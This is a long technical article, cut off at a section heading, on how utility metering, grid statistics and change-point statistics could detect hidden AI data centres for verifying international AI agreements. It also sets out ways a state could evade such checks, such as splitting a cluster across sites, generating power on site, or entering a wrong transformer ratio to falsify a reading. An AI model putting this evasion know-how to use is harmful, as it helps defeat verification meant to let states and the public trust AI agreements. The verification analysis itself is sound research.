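# How Much Extra Electrical Load Utility Metering and Grid Statistics Can Detect

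## What electricity records contain and who can read them

Power grids store very little electricity, so their operators have to measure both generation and use to keep them matched from second to second. They also have to bill customers, plan new lines and report to governments. All this work produces extensive records of where electricity came from and where it went, and a large increase in one customer's use will usually appear somewhere in them.

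An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips that work as one machine, generally in one data centre. The big ones draw between 100 megawatts and a gigawatt. Researchers who study international AI agreements are interested in how this demand shows up in electricity records, because a state that agrees to limit its own AI development will want to know that its rivals have no secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing does what its owner declares and checking that nobody has undeclared computing, including hidden data centres. Electricity records are mostly useful for detecting hidden data centres. The question is how small an *added load*, meaning new electricity demand that nobody has told the observer about, can be before it is undetectable in the records.

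### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which something uses energy at a given moment. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount that piles up when a draw of one megawatt lasts an hour. Control rooms work mostly in megawatts. Bills and annual statistics come in megawatt-hours or, for whole countries, in terawatt-hours (TWh), each of them a million megawatt-hours. For a load that never switches off, the conversion is a multiplication by the 8,760 hours in a year:

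100 MW × 8,760 h = 876,000 MWh = 0.876 TWh

1 GW × 8,760 h = 8,760,000 MWh = 8.76 TWh

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, counts about 3,975 TWh of sales by electricity providers in its national profile. A 1 GW cluster running all year would use the equivalent of 0.22 percent of that, and a 100 MW cluster 0.022 percent.

The multiplication assumes a *steady load*, one that stays nearly constant day and night and through the year. But a cluster's load varies from second to second when it trains a large model, because the chips repeatedly compute for a fraction of a second and then pause to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this cycle at 0.5 to 1.5 repetitions a second. In the simulation, the draw fell in each pause by an average of about 30 percent of the workload's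 peak. The paper found that a meter at the site must take at least two readings a second to detect the cycle. An hourly reading averages over thousands of cycles, so it doesn't show the variation.

Over hours and days, the load is close to flat because owners of expensive chips try to keep them busy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the pattern to look for in utility records as a high, continuous load that differs little between day and night, whereas most commercial buildings show a large difference. Training runs stop and start, and cooling equipment works harder in hot weather, so the load is only approximately steady. The approximation is reasonable for records with intervals of an hour or more, which include most of the records below.

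### From the power station to the bill

Electricity records start at the power station, which meters its output. Its *net generation* is that output minus the electricity it uses to run itself. In the United States, plant owners report net generation to EIA on the Power Plant Operations Report and describe their equipment on a separate annual form.

High-voltage lines then carry the electricity to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for local distribution. Instruments there log the flow through the transformers and outgoing lines. Apart from readings from the customer's own meter, these are the records taken closest to a large customer, but utilities seldom publish them.

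The *grid operator*, one level up, balances supply and demand over a region and records both. It typically calculates regional demand by adding the generation inside the region to the power flowing in from neighbouring regions and subtracting what flows out, rather than by adding up millions of customers' consumption in real time. The figure therefore includes energy lost as heat in the wires and any consumption that nobody bills. A cluster with no meter and no contract would still raise it, as long as the cluster drew its power from the grid.

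Utilities calculate billed sales from the meters on customers' premises. For each large customer, a utility has a name, an address and often a reading every few minutes. The utility and the statisticians then add sales together by customer class and area, so published tables don't show individual customers.

The last records are the monthly and annual statistics. EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2025) breaks the national total into generation by sector, imports, exports, sales to customers and "direct use". An annual volume with final figures follows after the year has closed. According to EIA, direct use covers electricity that commercial and industrial sites generate and use themselves, along with transfers to neighbouring or co-located facilities. This is *on-site generation*, power that never passes the utility's meter. The national profile lists direct use as 135 TWh, about what a steady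 15 GW load would use in a year. A cluster with its own gas turbines would be counted under direct use if its owner filed the forms, and otherwise would not appear in any category.

### The balance that ties the records together

Energy does not go missing, so the records have to add up. Over any region and any period:

supply + imports = recorded use + exports + losses + unrecorded use

Statisticians can read most of these terms off a form, but not losses and unrecorded use, because no meter measures either directly across a whole network. EIA calculates the two together by subtracting end use and exports from the sum of net generation and imports. It labels the result "losses and unaccounted for" and notes that the line also includes discrepancies found when balancing the table. The figure therefore combines heat lost in wires, theft, errors from faulty meters and late paperwork, and possibly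 concealed use.

Suppose a region generates 95 TWh in a year, imports 10 TWh, exports 5 TWh and records 93 TWh as used. The remainder is 7 TWh. If someone then adds a steady 100 MW load and generation rises to match, there are three possible outcomes.

If the utility bills the new customer, recorded use rises by 0.876 TWh along with generation, and the remainder rises only slightly because a little more energy is lost as heat in the wires. If the cluster takes power that nobody records as used, the remainder rises from 7 TWh to nearly 7.9 TWh, and how visible that is depends on how much the loss rate normally varies from year to year. If the cluster generates all its own power and reports none of it, none of the terms change.

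A government hiding a cluster from other governments would have little reason to steal electricity from its own utility. It could give the site an ordinary industrial name and pay the bill. Recorded use would then include the cluster's electricity and the balance would still close, so a balance that closes is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

Generation and retail sales also grow at different rates in an ordinary year. EIA's *What's New for the Electric Power Annual 2024* gives growth from 2023 to 2024 as 3.0 percent for utility-scale generation and 2.6 percent for retail sales. On roughly 4,000 TWh, that difference of 0.4 percentage points is about 16 TWh, or the consumption of nearly two one-gigawatt clusters running all year. Trade, direct use, losses and rounding can all contribute to such a gap, so it isn't evidence of a hidden data centre, but it gives a rough sense of how much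 the remainder between generation and sales can shift in a year.

### Three observers

How much of this trail an outsider can follow depends on access, and it helps to fix three observers.

The *reader of public data* can use what the grid operator and the statistics agency publish, plus news reports, permits and satellite pictures. This reader can estimate total electricity use well but data-centre use poorly, even in the United States. In March 2026 EIA (2026) launched three pilot studies of data-centre energy use, in Texas, in Washington state and around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies there and asked each to report on at least one site. Participation is voluntary, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the pilots reach only a fraction of the country's data centres. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told senators in the agency's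 reply that a mandatory national survey will follow, and that the pilots also collect information about on-site generation. EIA's caution follows its 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners, which it began under emergency authority and halted after two mining companies sued (Kearney, Reuters).

Other public sources fill part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that private firms hold data sets with direct or proxy information. Epoch AI, a research group, maps large AI data centres from permits and satellite images. Most owners of these data centres are not trying to hide them, but Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many sites under 100 MW may be too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it.

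The *inspector whom the utility helps* can see the substation logs and customer accounts and ask questions about them, which is a far stronger position. But the utility itself cannot see past the customer's meter. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, grid operators and utilities can track a facility's total load, but in most jurisdictions nobody outside the companies can see the full breakdown of how a data centre uses its electricity. This affects grid planners too. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, reports that the body overseeing the reliability of the North American grid issued its rarest level of alert on 4 May 2026 over the way data-centre loads behave, and argues that data collection has not kept up with the growth.

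(The power meters that Baker and colleagues propose are a different tool. They would sit inside AI data centres that inspectors already know about, and would help check whether the declared computing adds up.)

The *foreign intelligence service holding internal grid data* may have the same substation logs as the inspector, obtained through a spy or a hacked server. But it cannot ask the utility what a new 100 MW customer makes, and its copy may be partial or out of date. Operators need accurate internal numbers to run the grid, so internal data is probably harder to fake than a published table. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence as one of six layers of verification and consider it feasible without the other side's consent. They also call its effectiveness unclear and its findings harder for third parties to check, which would matter if one state had to persuade others that a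 violation had occurred.

### Noticing, locating, identifying

People often say that a cluster's power use would "give it away", and the phrase covers three different achievements.

*Noticing* a load means concluding that demand is higher than weather, season and economic growth would explain. *Locating* it means tracing the excess to a particular substation, line or customer's site. *Identifying* it means establishing that the electricity runs AI chips rather than an aluminium smelter or a cold store.

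Detecting a load, locating it and identifying its purpose are separate tasks, and a record that supports one may not support the others. A national statistic might show an unexplained rise without showing where in the country it came from. A utility that connects a new customer knows where the load is before any power flows, but may not know what it is for. Steady demand helps with identification only up to a point, since many industrial customers run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that even a constant 10 MW load, though visible to the utility, does not stand out as AI.

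Identifying a training run from power data alone might require the fast fluctuations that hourly records average out. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide, the method of Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 percent of training runs from a site's power draw, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. They note that the power traces came from a model, because no measurements from a multi-chip facility were available, and that the detector responds to a periodic schedule, so other machinery with a similar rhythm would set it off. The method also requires a meter on the right building, so someone must already have located the site.

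### What the verification proposals claim

Two surveys of verification methods brought electricity monitoring into the discussion of AI agreements, and later work cites both.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists "energy monitoring" among the methods a state can use without another state's permission. The paper describes a passive form, which relies on grid data from espionage, and an active form, which uses devices to measure activity on the grid. A state would measure the electricity that reaches a data centre, convert it into an approximate number of arithmetic operations, and compare that number with the agreed limit. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's electricity consumption with its reported growth to test whether the growth figures were exaggerated.

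This is a good precedent for passive monitoring, but it concerns a whole economy, where the errors of interest are far larger than one building's consumption. Wasil and colleagues also name countermeasures (masking the energy use, or putting the data centre inside a power plant) and concede that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. They describe a concealed facility's energy needs as "difficult to hide", but elsewhere call the method plausible in theory but "unproven in practice". These assessments are in tension, though both could be true. The paper gives no detection limit, which would show how large a hidden load must be for the method to find it.

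In the "power grid analysis" entry of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose surveillance of existing grids and off-grid generation. They estimate that 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draw about 130 MW. This is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, based on the data sheet for Nvidia's own H100 server. Running continuously for a year, the chips would use 1.14 TWh. Scher and Thiergart also note that naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state could perhaps power a cluster of this size without using the grid.

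In an appendix, they argue against relying on the method because a training run can be spread across several buildings. If 100,000 chips were split over 20 sites, each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW. They compare this to the load of some 5,500 American homes and judge it too small to be useful for finding secret data centres. They also cite an improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, which would cut the power needed for the same computing from 130 MW today to about 51 MW in two years.

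These are sensible considerations, but 6 MW is a judgement about size and 130 MW is an estimate of consumption, so neither is a detection limit. Setting a limit requires a particular record, a way of predicting what demand would have been without the added load, and a stated tolerance for error. The *smallest detectable load* is the least added load that a given method finds with a stated probability at a stated rate of false alarms. Neither survey gives one. The choice of record can also determine whether splitting the load across 20 sites hides it. At a substation, 6 MW is much harder to detect than 130 MW, but in a national total the 20 sites still add up to 130 MW, so the split hides nothing.

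## How small a change a noisy demand series can reveal

A cold week, a public holiday or the closure of a steel mill can change regional electricity demand by as much as a large hidden data centre would. The smallest detectable load therefore depends heavily on how accurately analysts can predict what demand would have been without the data centre.

### Predicting demand and subtracting

That prediction is the *demand baseline*, the demand expected from weather, calendar and economic trend if nobody had added a load. An analyst would usually estimate it by regressing a few years of past demand on temperature, weekday, holidays, season and growth. Subtracting the baseline from measured demand leaves the *residual*, which averages about zero as long as the baseline stays accurate. A new steady load of 300 MW raises every later residual by 300 MW. To look for such a load, the analyst picks a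 date and subtracts the average residual before it from the average residual after it.

The baseline must not use demand from after the date, or it will include the load it is meant to reveal. This rules out many ordinary forecasts. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) describes forecasts that draw on recent demand as "self-healing" because they gradually move to the new level after a lasting shift, so their errors shrink even though the extra demand remains. A grid operator who watches only day-ahead forecast errors could detect a cluster for a few days and then stop detecting it while it is still running.

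A better baseline leaves smaller residuals, which lowers the detection limit in proportion. People who monitor rivers face the same problem when they test whether a change in farming has made the water cleaner. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Minimum Detectable Change Analysis* (2011) cites a sulfate study in which accounting for rainfall and season reduced both the unexplained variation and the smallest detectable change by 32 percent.

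### The detection formula

Even with no added load, the two averages will differ a little by chance. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that chance difference. The smallest detectable load is a multiple of it:

smallest detectable load = (z for false alarms + z for power) × standard error

*Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) uses the same formula to plan experiments in online marketplaces. Each z is a quantile of the normal distribution, a distance from the centre measured in standard errors. An analyst who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm raises the alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. A load of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass that threshold only half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the measured difference as to raise it. To pass it 80 percent of the time (a *power* of 80 percent), the load must be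 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8.

Take an invented region that averages 10 GW, with daily residuals that have a standard deviation of 200 MW, or 2 percent of demand. The analyst compares the 90 days before a date with the 90 days after it. If each day's residual were independent of the last, the standard error would be

200 MW × √(1/90 + 1/90) = 30 MW

and the smallest detectable load would be about 84 MW. That would be good news for anyone hoping to catch a 100 MW cluster, but it's wrong by a factor of three.

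### Why 90 days count as ten

Residuals on neighbouring days resemble each other. If a heat wave pushes demand above the baseline on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday. Kirchner (1996), in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, lists overlooked trends and overlooked seasonal effects among the common causes of such correlation. Because of this correlation, 90 days of residuals carry less information than 90 independent readings.

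When the correlation ρ between one day and the next fades geometrically (0.8 after one day, 0.64 after two, and so on), a standard approximation gives the number of independent observations that would be worth as much:

effective sample = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.8 and n = 90 this is 90 × 0.2 / 1.8 = 10. The standard error becomes

200 MW × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 89 MW

and multiplying by 2.8 gives a smallest detectable load of about 250 MW, or 2.5 percent of the region's average demand. A 100 MW cluster would set off the alarm about one time in five.

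An analyst who ignores the correlation will overstate the test's sensitivity and get too many false alarms. The alarm would go off at 1.96 × 30 = 58 MW, but chance differences are typically 89 MW, so about half of all comparisons with no added load would raise a false alarm, instead of the intended 5 percent. Planners can avoid this mistake by modelling the correlation. In the simulations of *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), those who modelled it correctly predicted almost exactly the power they got, as long as no units dropped out of the data. But correlation still reduces power even when the analyst knows about it. *Joint Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Beta Regression for Panel Data* (2026) simulated ten parallel series with strong, persistent correlation and found less than 50 percent power after 30 periods, even for an 8 percent effect. Power did not pass 95 percent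 until 200 periods.

Reading the meter more often won't help much in detecting a small change, since demand is usually even more alike in consecutive hours than on consecutive days. Partly for this reason, EPA recommends lengthening the record rather than sampling more often.

The 250 MW figure also depends on a few conventions, which matter when comparing it with other published limits. EPA sets power at 50 percent, so its formula leaves out the 0.84. The same region would then get a limit of 175 MW, and the analyst would miss a load of that size half the time. An analyst who is testing only for increases can use a one-sided test, which lowers the limit from 250 MW to about 220 MW. An analyst who has to estimate the noise from the same 20 effective observations should use a *t* distribution instead of the normal one, which raises the limit to about 265 MW.

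### Drift puts a floor under the limit

Under the assumptions so far, more data always helps. About 19 months of data on each side of the date would be enough to detect 100 MW in the invented region.

The complication is *drift*, a slow unexplained movement of the residual over months or years. Households buy heat pumps and electric cars, put solar panels on their roofs, move in and move out. A baseline catches part of this through its growth term, but some is left over. Averaging more days reduces errors that come and go within the averaging period, whereas drift moves the whole average. The two kinds of error combine as squares:

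total standard error = √(sampling error² + drift²)

Suppose drift typically moves the average by 100 MW between the two periods. The total standard error is then √(89² + 100²) = 134 MW, and the smallest detectable load rises from 250 MW to about 375 MW. The next table shows that measuring for longer helps little once drift is included.

| Days on each side of the date | Limit without drift | Limit with 100 MW of drift |
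|---|---|---|
| 30 | 430 MW | 520 MW |
| 90 | 250 MW | 375 MW |
| 365 | 125 MW | 305 MW |
| 1,095 | 70 MW | 290 MW |
| Unlimited | 0 MW | 280 MW |

The right-hand column probably makes the longer records look more sensitive than they are, because it assumes 100 MW of drift for every record length. Two three-year averages are centred three years apart, and a region can change a lot in that time.

Drift is hard to determine because meters don't measure it directly. An analyst has to estimate it from how far the residual shifted in earlier years, assuming that nobody was adding hidden clusters then.

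### Using the night and the neighbours

Because more data eventually stops lowering the detection limit, a less noisy series may help more. One candidate is the daily minimum, which usually falls in the small hours. A steady load adds as many megawatts then as at noon, but offices are shut and rooftop solar produces nothing. If the residuals of the night-time minimum had a standard deviation of 140 MW instead of 200 MW, with the same correlation between days, the 250 MW detection limit would fall to 175 MW.

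The size of the gain depends on the region. Where people heat with electricity or charge cars overnight, the minimum may be no easier to predict than the average. The minimum is also a single reading per day, so a meter error affects it more than it affects the average.

Comparing a region with a neighbour can also help, because the two share weather and economic conditions. EPA's guide describes the equivalent method for rivers, which uses a second, untreated catchment to estimate the effect of weather alone. If the two regions' residuals have a correlation of 0.8, using one to predict the other reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 200 MW to 120 MW, and the detection limit to about 150 MW. The comparison also removes any drift the two regions share. It fails if the neighbour gains a data centre at the same time.

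### Steps and ramps

All of these figures assume that the load arrives at once and stays. *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, a guide to evaluating health policies, calls this a step change and distinguishes it from a ramp, which grows a little in each period. An operator who fills a building with chips over a year produces something closer to a ramp, which is much harder to detect.

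If a load grows evenly over 365 days, two neighbouring 90-day averages in the middle of that year differ by only 90/365 of its final size, or about a quarter. A comparison that could detect a sudden increase of 250 MW would therefore detect this gradual one only if it reached about 1 GW by the end of the year.

The analyst could instead compare the 90 days before the ramp with the 90 days after it finishes. The difference then includes the full load, but the two averages are centred 455 days apart instead of 90. If drift behaves like a random walk, its typical size grows with the square root of the gap, from 100 MW to about 225 MW. The limit would then be around 680 MW.

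Ordinary growth is also a ramp, so a baseline with a freely fitted growth term can absorb the cluster's load completely. Even for a step, estimating the growth rate from the same 180 days doubles the standard error, which raises the detection limit without drift from 250 MW to 500 MW. Estimating the growth rate from earlier years avoids this increase but assumes that the rate hasn't changed.

Climate scientists have argued for decades about how to detect trends in noisy data. Weatherhead et al. (1998) concluded that detecting most expected environmental trends would take several decades of high-quality data. Cohn and Lins (2005) argue that people seldom disagree about the size of an observed trend, but that its statistical significance depends on subjective assumptions about the underlying random process. A gradual 300 MW rise in a region's demand could likewise be very significant under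 one model of drift and insignificant under another, and the demand record alone might not be enough to determine which model is right.

### Six hundred comparisons

An agency looking for a secret cluster wouldn't know which region to watch or when. If it tests 50 regions at the end of every month for a year, it makes 600 comparisons. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about 30 of them will raise an alarm even if nobody has built a cluster.

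The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent false-alarm rate by 600, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the search below 5 percent. The threshold for each comparison rises from 1.96 to about 3.93 standard errors. Adding 0.84 for power gives 4.8, and the smallest detectable load in the invented region rises from 250 MW to about 430 MW, or from 375 MW to about 640 MW with drift. These figures use normal quantiles, an assumption that starts to matter this far into the tail. If the noise is estimated from 20 effective observations, 430 MW becomes about 530 MW.

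The correction is somewhat too strict, because successive monthly tests in a region share most of their data. Limiting false alarms may also be the wrong aim. An agency with satellite pictures could treat the alarms as leads, discard the half that are drops in demand, and investigate the remaining 15 or so. This keeps the detection limit at 250 MW but requires follow-up work, because an alarm at that level means little without other evidence.

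### When nobody knows the date

Monthly tests are a crude way to handle an unknown start date. Statisticians have better ones, called change-point tests.

A *structural-break test* takes a finished record, makes the before-and-after comparison at every possible date, and keeps the largest difference. The largest of many chance differences is bigger than a typical one, so the test needs a higher threshold. In standard tables for a single shift, the threshold is about 2.9 standard errors when the search leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the record. For a change in the middle of the invented region's 180 days, that means a limit of about 340 MW without drift.

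Changes near the end of the record are harder to find, although an inspector would most want to know about a recent cluster. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) found in simulations that statistical power falls as the change approaches either end, because the shorter segment sets the effective sample size. With 90 days before a known date but only 30 after it, the invented region's 250 MW limit rises to about 355 MW. The theory in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) ties detectability to the length of the shorter segment times the square of the jump, so for a load half the size, that segment must be four times as long.

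A *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, works on data as they arrive. To look for a 250 MW load, the analyst subtracts half of the load (125 MW) from each day's residual and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it falls below zero. Residuals of 200, 50 and 300 MW would take it to 75, then back to 0, then to 175. Noise keeps returning the total to zero, while a real load pushes it up day after day until it crosses a threshold. E. S. Page published this recursion in the 1950s for independent observations.

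Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, adapt it to correlated data and search over all sizes of change at once. They first subtract from each reading the part that previous readings predict. In the invented region, this means subtracting 0.8 of yesterday's residual from today's, which reduces the noise from 200 MW to 120 MW but also shrinks the signal. A new 250 MW load shows up in full on its first day, but as only 50 MW on each later day because the subtraction removes the other 200 MW. The first day therefore provides much of the evidence. For a known date, making full use of that day's reading would lower the limit from 250 MW to about 205 MW, but only if the whole load arrived overnight.

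In simulations by Fan and colleagues, the adapted test found changes faster than the ordinary one when correlation was strong, and about equally fast when it was weak. But with strong correlation and a short training period, the adapted test did worse because it had to estimate the correlation from too little data. Fan and colleagues also ran both tests on network traffic from a telecommunications company. In one data set the adapted test reported 4,030 changes and the ordinary test 889, but nobody knows how many were real. The training period there was 1,000 readings, which a telecoms network produces quickly but which would take almost three years to collect from daily electricity demand.

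Analysts sometimes set the threshold by shuffling the data many times and seeing how large a change appears by chance. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that shuffling individual observations destroys the correlation between them, which makes the threshold too low when that correlation is positive. Shuffling blocks of consecutive days instead can preserve most of the correlation.

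### Breaks that were never there

The formula for the effective sample assumes that correlation dies out quickly. Nikseresht studies *long memory*, in which it fades so slowly that a residual from months ago still has some bearing on today's. A memory parameter between 0 and 0.5 sets how slowly. This is a halfway house between ordinary correlation and drift, since more data still helps, but very little. At a parameter of 0 the analyst needs four times as much data to halve the standard error. At 0.2 it takes ten times as much, and at 0.3 it takes 32 times. (Nikseresht's estimates for two US grids were 0.10 and 0.20.)

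Nikseresht proves that if a common method for counting breaks treats such residuals as independent, it will almost certainly report at least one break in a long enough record that has none. In simulations of series without breaks, with a parameter of 0.3, the method found an average of 3.3 breaks per series, while a method that estimates memory and breaks together found 0.1.

Conversely, real shifts in level can be mistaken for long memory, which is arguably worse for someone trying to detect a cluster. When Nikseresht simulated series with two real shifts in level and no long memory, a standard estimate of the memory parameter came out at 0.38. An analyst who accepted that estimate could widen the error bars and dismiss a real cluster as slow natural variation.

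The paper's own detector is guaranteed to keep false alarms at least a chosen number of days apart on average, however long the memory, provided that the analyst knows the true correlation structure. But longer memory delays detection, much more for loads close in size to the noise than for loads well above it. Suppose the typical one-day-ahead error is 120 MW and the detector allows one false alarm in five years. In theory, a 120 MW shift then takes 16 days to find with no memory, 67 days with a memory parameter of 0.2 and 350 days at 0.3. For a 240 MW shift, the delays are 4, 8 and 14 days. Delays in simulation were 5 to 55 percent longer than predicted.

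### One big cluster or many small ones

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data*, test many correlated series together for a change. One statistic takes the largest change in any series, which suits a change confined to a few of them. Another adds up the squared changes across all the series, which suits a widespread change. Since the kind of change isn't known in advance, they combine the two statistics and prove that the combination is valid for data with short-lived correlation.

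A state could make its cluster harder to detect by splitting it across regions. A simplified example has 20 copies of the invented region, with independent noise and no drift. Testing each region separately for a change at a known date, with a threshold corrected for 20 tests, can detect a single cluster of about 345 MW or more. Testing the sum of all 20 regions can detect a load spread evenly among them only if it reaches about 56 MW in each, or more than 1.1 GW in total, because adding the regions also adds their noise. A 500 MW cluster would probably be detected if it were all in one region, but would probably be missed by both tests if it were divided evenly among the 20.

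## Substation meters

A substation serves far fewer customers than a region does, so a cluster accounts for a much larger share of its load. An observer with the readings would easily notice a load of 100 MW or more. Obtaining those readings and judging whether to trust them is harder.

### How the meter works

The voltage and current on a high-voltage line are far too large for a meter to take directly, so utilities install *instrument transformers*, which produce scaled-down copies of both. ABB's *Instrument Transformers* gives typical outputs of 0 to 5 amperes from a current transformer and 115 to 120 volts from a voltage transformer. The meter continuously multiplies the two outputs to get power, scales the result up by the transformers' ratios, and adds up the energy over each billing interval.

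For example, 500 MW at 230,000 volts means about 1,255 amperes in each of a line's three conductors. A current transformer with a ratio of 2,000 to 5 reduces that to 3.1 amperes. The technician who sets up the meter has to enter the ratio, because 3.1 amperes could also come from a smaller flow through a transformer with a different ratio. Entering the wrong ratio is an easy way to falsify a reading, since the reading still rises and falls with the actual flow.

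Each of the three devices has an *accuracy class*, which limits its error. ISED's *Specifications for the approval of measuring instrument transformers*, a Canadian government document, defines the class as a designation for a transformer whose errors stay within specified limits under prescribed conditions of use. The class number is roughly the percentage error permitted at the rated current or voltage.

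Most countries follow the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its standard for meters that work through instrument transformers, IEC (2020), has accuracy classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S, where the S means that the limits extend to low currents. The IEC's 2012 standard for current transformers, which has an interpretation sheet (IEC, 2022), has measuring classes from 0.1 to 5, with 0.2S and 0.5S variants.

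Voltimum's *A high accuracy standard for electricity meters* describes a North American standard with meter classes of 0.2 and 0.5, and a later edition of that standard added 0.1. For instrument transformers, UFGS, a guide specification for US government construction, lists classes 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. ERCOT (2022), the grid operator for most of Texas, requires class 0.3 for the transformers behind its *settlement meters*, which determine who pays whom, and allows 0.15.

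### Combining the errors

If the three errors are independent, they combine as squares:

√(0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.47 percent

On a substation carrying 500 MW, that is about 2.3 MW. If all three devices erred by their full allowance in the same direction, the total would be 0.8 percent, or 4 MW. Other combinations give similar results:

| Current transformer | Voltage transformer | Meter | Combined error | On 500 MW |
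|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.29% | 1.5 MW |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35% | 1.7 MW |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.47% | 2.3 MW |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87% | 4.3 MW |

British rules for large circuits set a limit on the whole chain instead. *Private Network Agreement Annex 7* (2017), a metering specification for generators with government-backed contracts, allows an overall error of 0.5 percent on circuits above 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA, about 100 MW for a data centre). This limit applies from 10 to 120 percent of rated current, and the limits are looser below 10 percent. Readings would be less accurate only at a nearly empty site, where the error in megawatts would still be small.

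For an analyst looking for an added load, the error is probably even smaller than 2.3 MW. Much of the error comes from how the manufacturer built the transformers, and it changes little from month to month. A meter that reads 0.4 percent high in March will probably read about 0.4 percent high in June, so most of the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one month from the other. The remaining error is 0.4 percent of the change, or 0.4 MW for a new 100 MW load.

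Control rooms mostly use *telemetry*, live measurements sent every few seconds so that staff can run the grid. It's generally less exact than settlement metering, partly because it may come from transformers meant for protection equipment. ABB explains that metering transformers need high accuracy in the normal operating range, while protection transformers need to respond proportionally over a much wider range, including faults. If telemetry were off by 2 percent, the error on a 500 MW substation would be 10 MW. A foreign intelligence service that broke into a control room would more likely find telemetry than settlement data, but it could still easily detect a 100 MW cluster.

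### Why a cluster connects at high voltage

Sending 100 MW over a local distribution line at 12,500 volts would take about 4,600 amperes per conductor. A line built for 600 amperes at that voltage carries about 13 MW, so the site would need eight such lines. At 138,000 volts, the same power takes about 420 amperes. Heat loss in a given wire rises with the square of the current, so the higher voltage cuts that loss by more than 99 percent.

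A utility will therefore normally connect a load this large to the transmission network, often through a substation that serves nobody else. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) models three facilities with typical connections. Two have a nominal size of 700 MW and connect at 230,000 volts, and the third has a nominal size of 300 MW and connects at 138,000 volts. At a new dedicated substation, the meter starts near zero, so the observer hardly needs a demand baseline. Anyone who holds the readings can see both the load and its location.

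If the cluster shares a substation, unpredictable changes in the other customers' demand limit detection far more than meter error does. Suppose those customers use 500 MW on average and their daily residuals have a standard deviation of 20 MW. That is 4 percent of their demand, twice the share assumed for the invented region in the previous section, because small areas are usually harder to predict. In megawatts, the standard deviation is a tenth of the region's. With the same correlation between days and 90 days of data on each side of a known date, the smallest detectable load is also a tenth as large, or 25 MW without drift. A 100 MW cluster would raise the substation's demand five standard deviations above the baseline on its first full day.

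Splitting a cluster into smaller sites can still hide it from an observer who has only substation totals. Each 6 MW site that Scher and Thiergart describe would fall well below the 25 MW limit. But each site's own meter would measure its load to within about 0.03 MW, so an inspector with access to customer accounts could add up all 20 sites if something linked them.

### Who controls the meter

The customer generally doesn't control the meter that measures a large load. In Texas, ERCOT (2010) required the utility to pay for installing and maintaining settlement meters. ERCOT's 2022 guide also requires the utility to have the instrument transformers tested and to submit the results. In Britain, specialist companies called meter operator agents do this work. Elexon (2012), which administers the wholesale electricity market's rules, specified how often they must calibrate and test the equipment.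 Elexon's *Code of Practice 1* (2025), which applies to circuits above 100 MVA, includes rules on seals, passwords and data access.

Some connections have two meters. The British annex calls for a main meter and a check meter. ERCOT's 2010 rules required back-up meters for generators and for points where power can flow both ways, but didn't list ordinary loads. A second meter protects well against a fault in the first, but less well against tampering, because the British annex lets both meters share one set of current transformers. Anyone who interfered with those transformers would lower both readings equally.

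These rules work best when the parties have opposing interests, such as a customer who wants a low reading and a utility that wants an accurate or high one. In a state that is hiding a cluster, the government might direct the customer, the utility and the grid operator, and seals and passwords offer little protection when everyone who holds them cooperates. A foreign inspector would want to seal the equipment independently or, better, install a separate meter with its own transformers.

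### Who can see the readings

Utilities seldom publish substation readings, but some distribution companies in Britain publish half-hourly flows for individual substations on open-data portals. Their networks in England and Wales operate at up to 132,000 volts, so a 100 MW data centre could in principle appear in the data. But when a substation serves one customer, its flow is that customer's consumption, and the distribution company would have commercial and possibly security reasons to withhold or anonymise the readings. The substations most useful for finding a cluster are therefore among the least likely to appear.

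Utilities can restrict access to live meter data even for their own customers. The *Specification for Remote Telemetry of Interconnections* from CenterPoint Energy, a Texas utility, prohibits sending customers live data from settlement meters through the utility's telemetry unit or through a direct connection. The rule covers only those two channels, but it suggests that an outsider should not expect to get a live feed by asking.

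Someone with only public data can therefore rarely use this method. An inspector or intelligence service that has the logs must still consider whether they are genuine.

### Checking one meter against another

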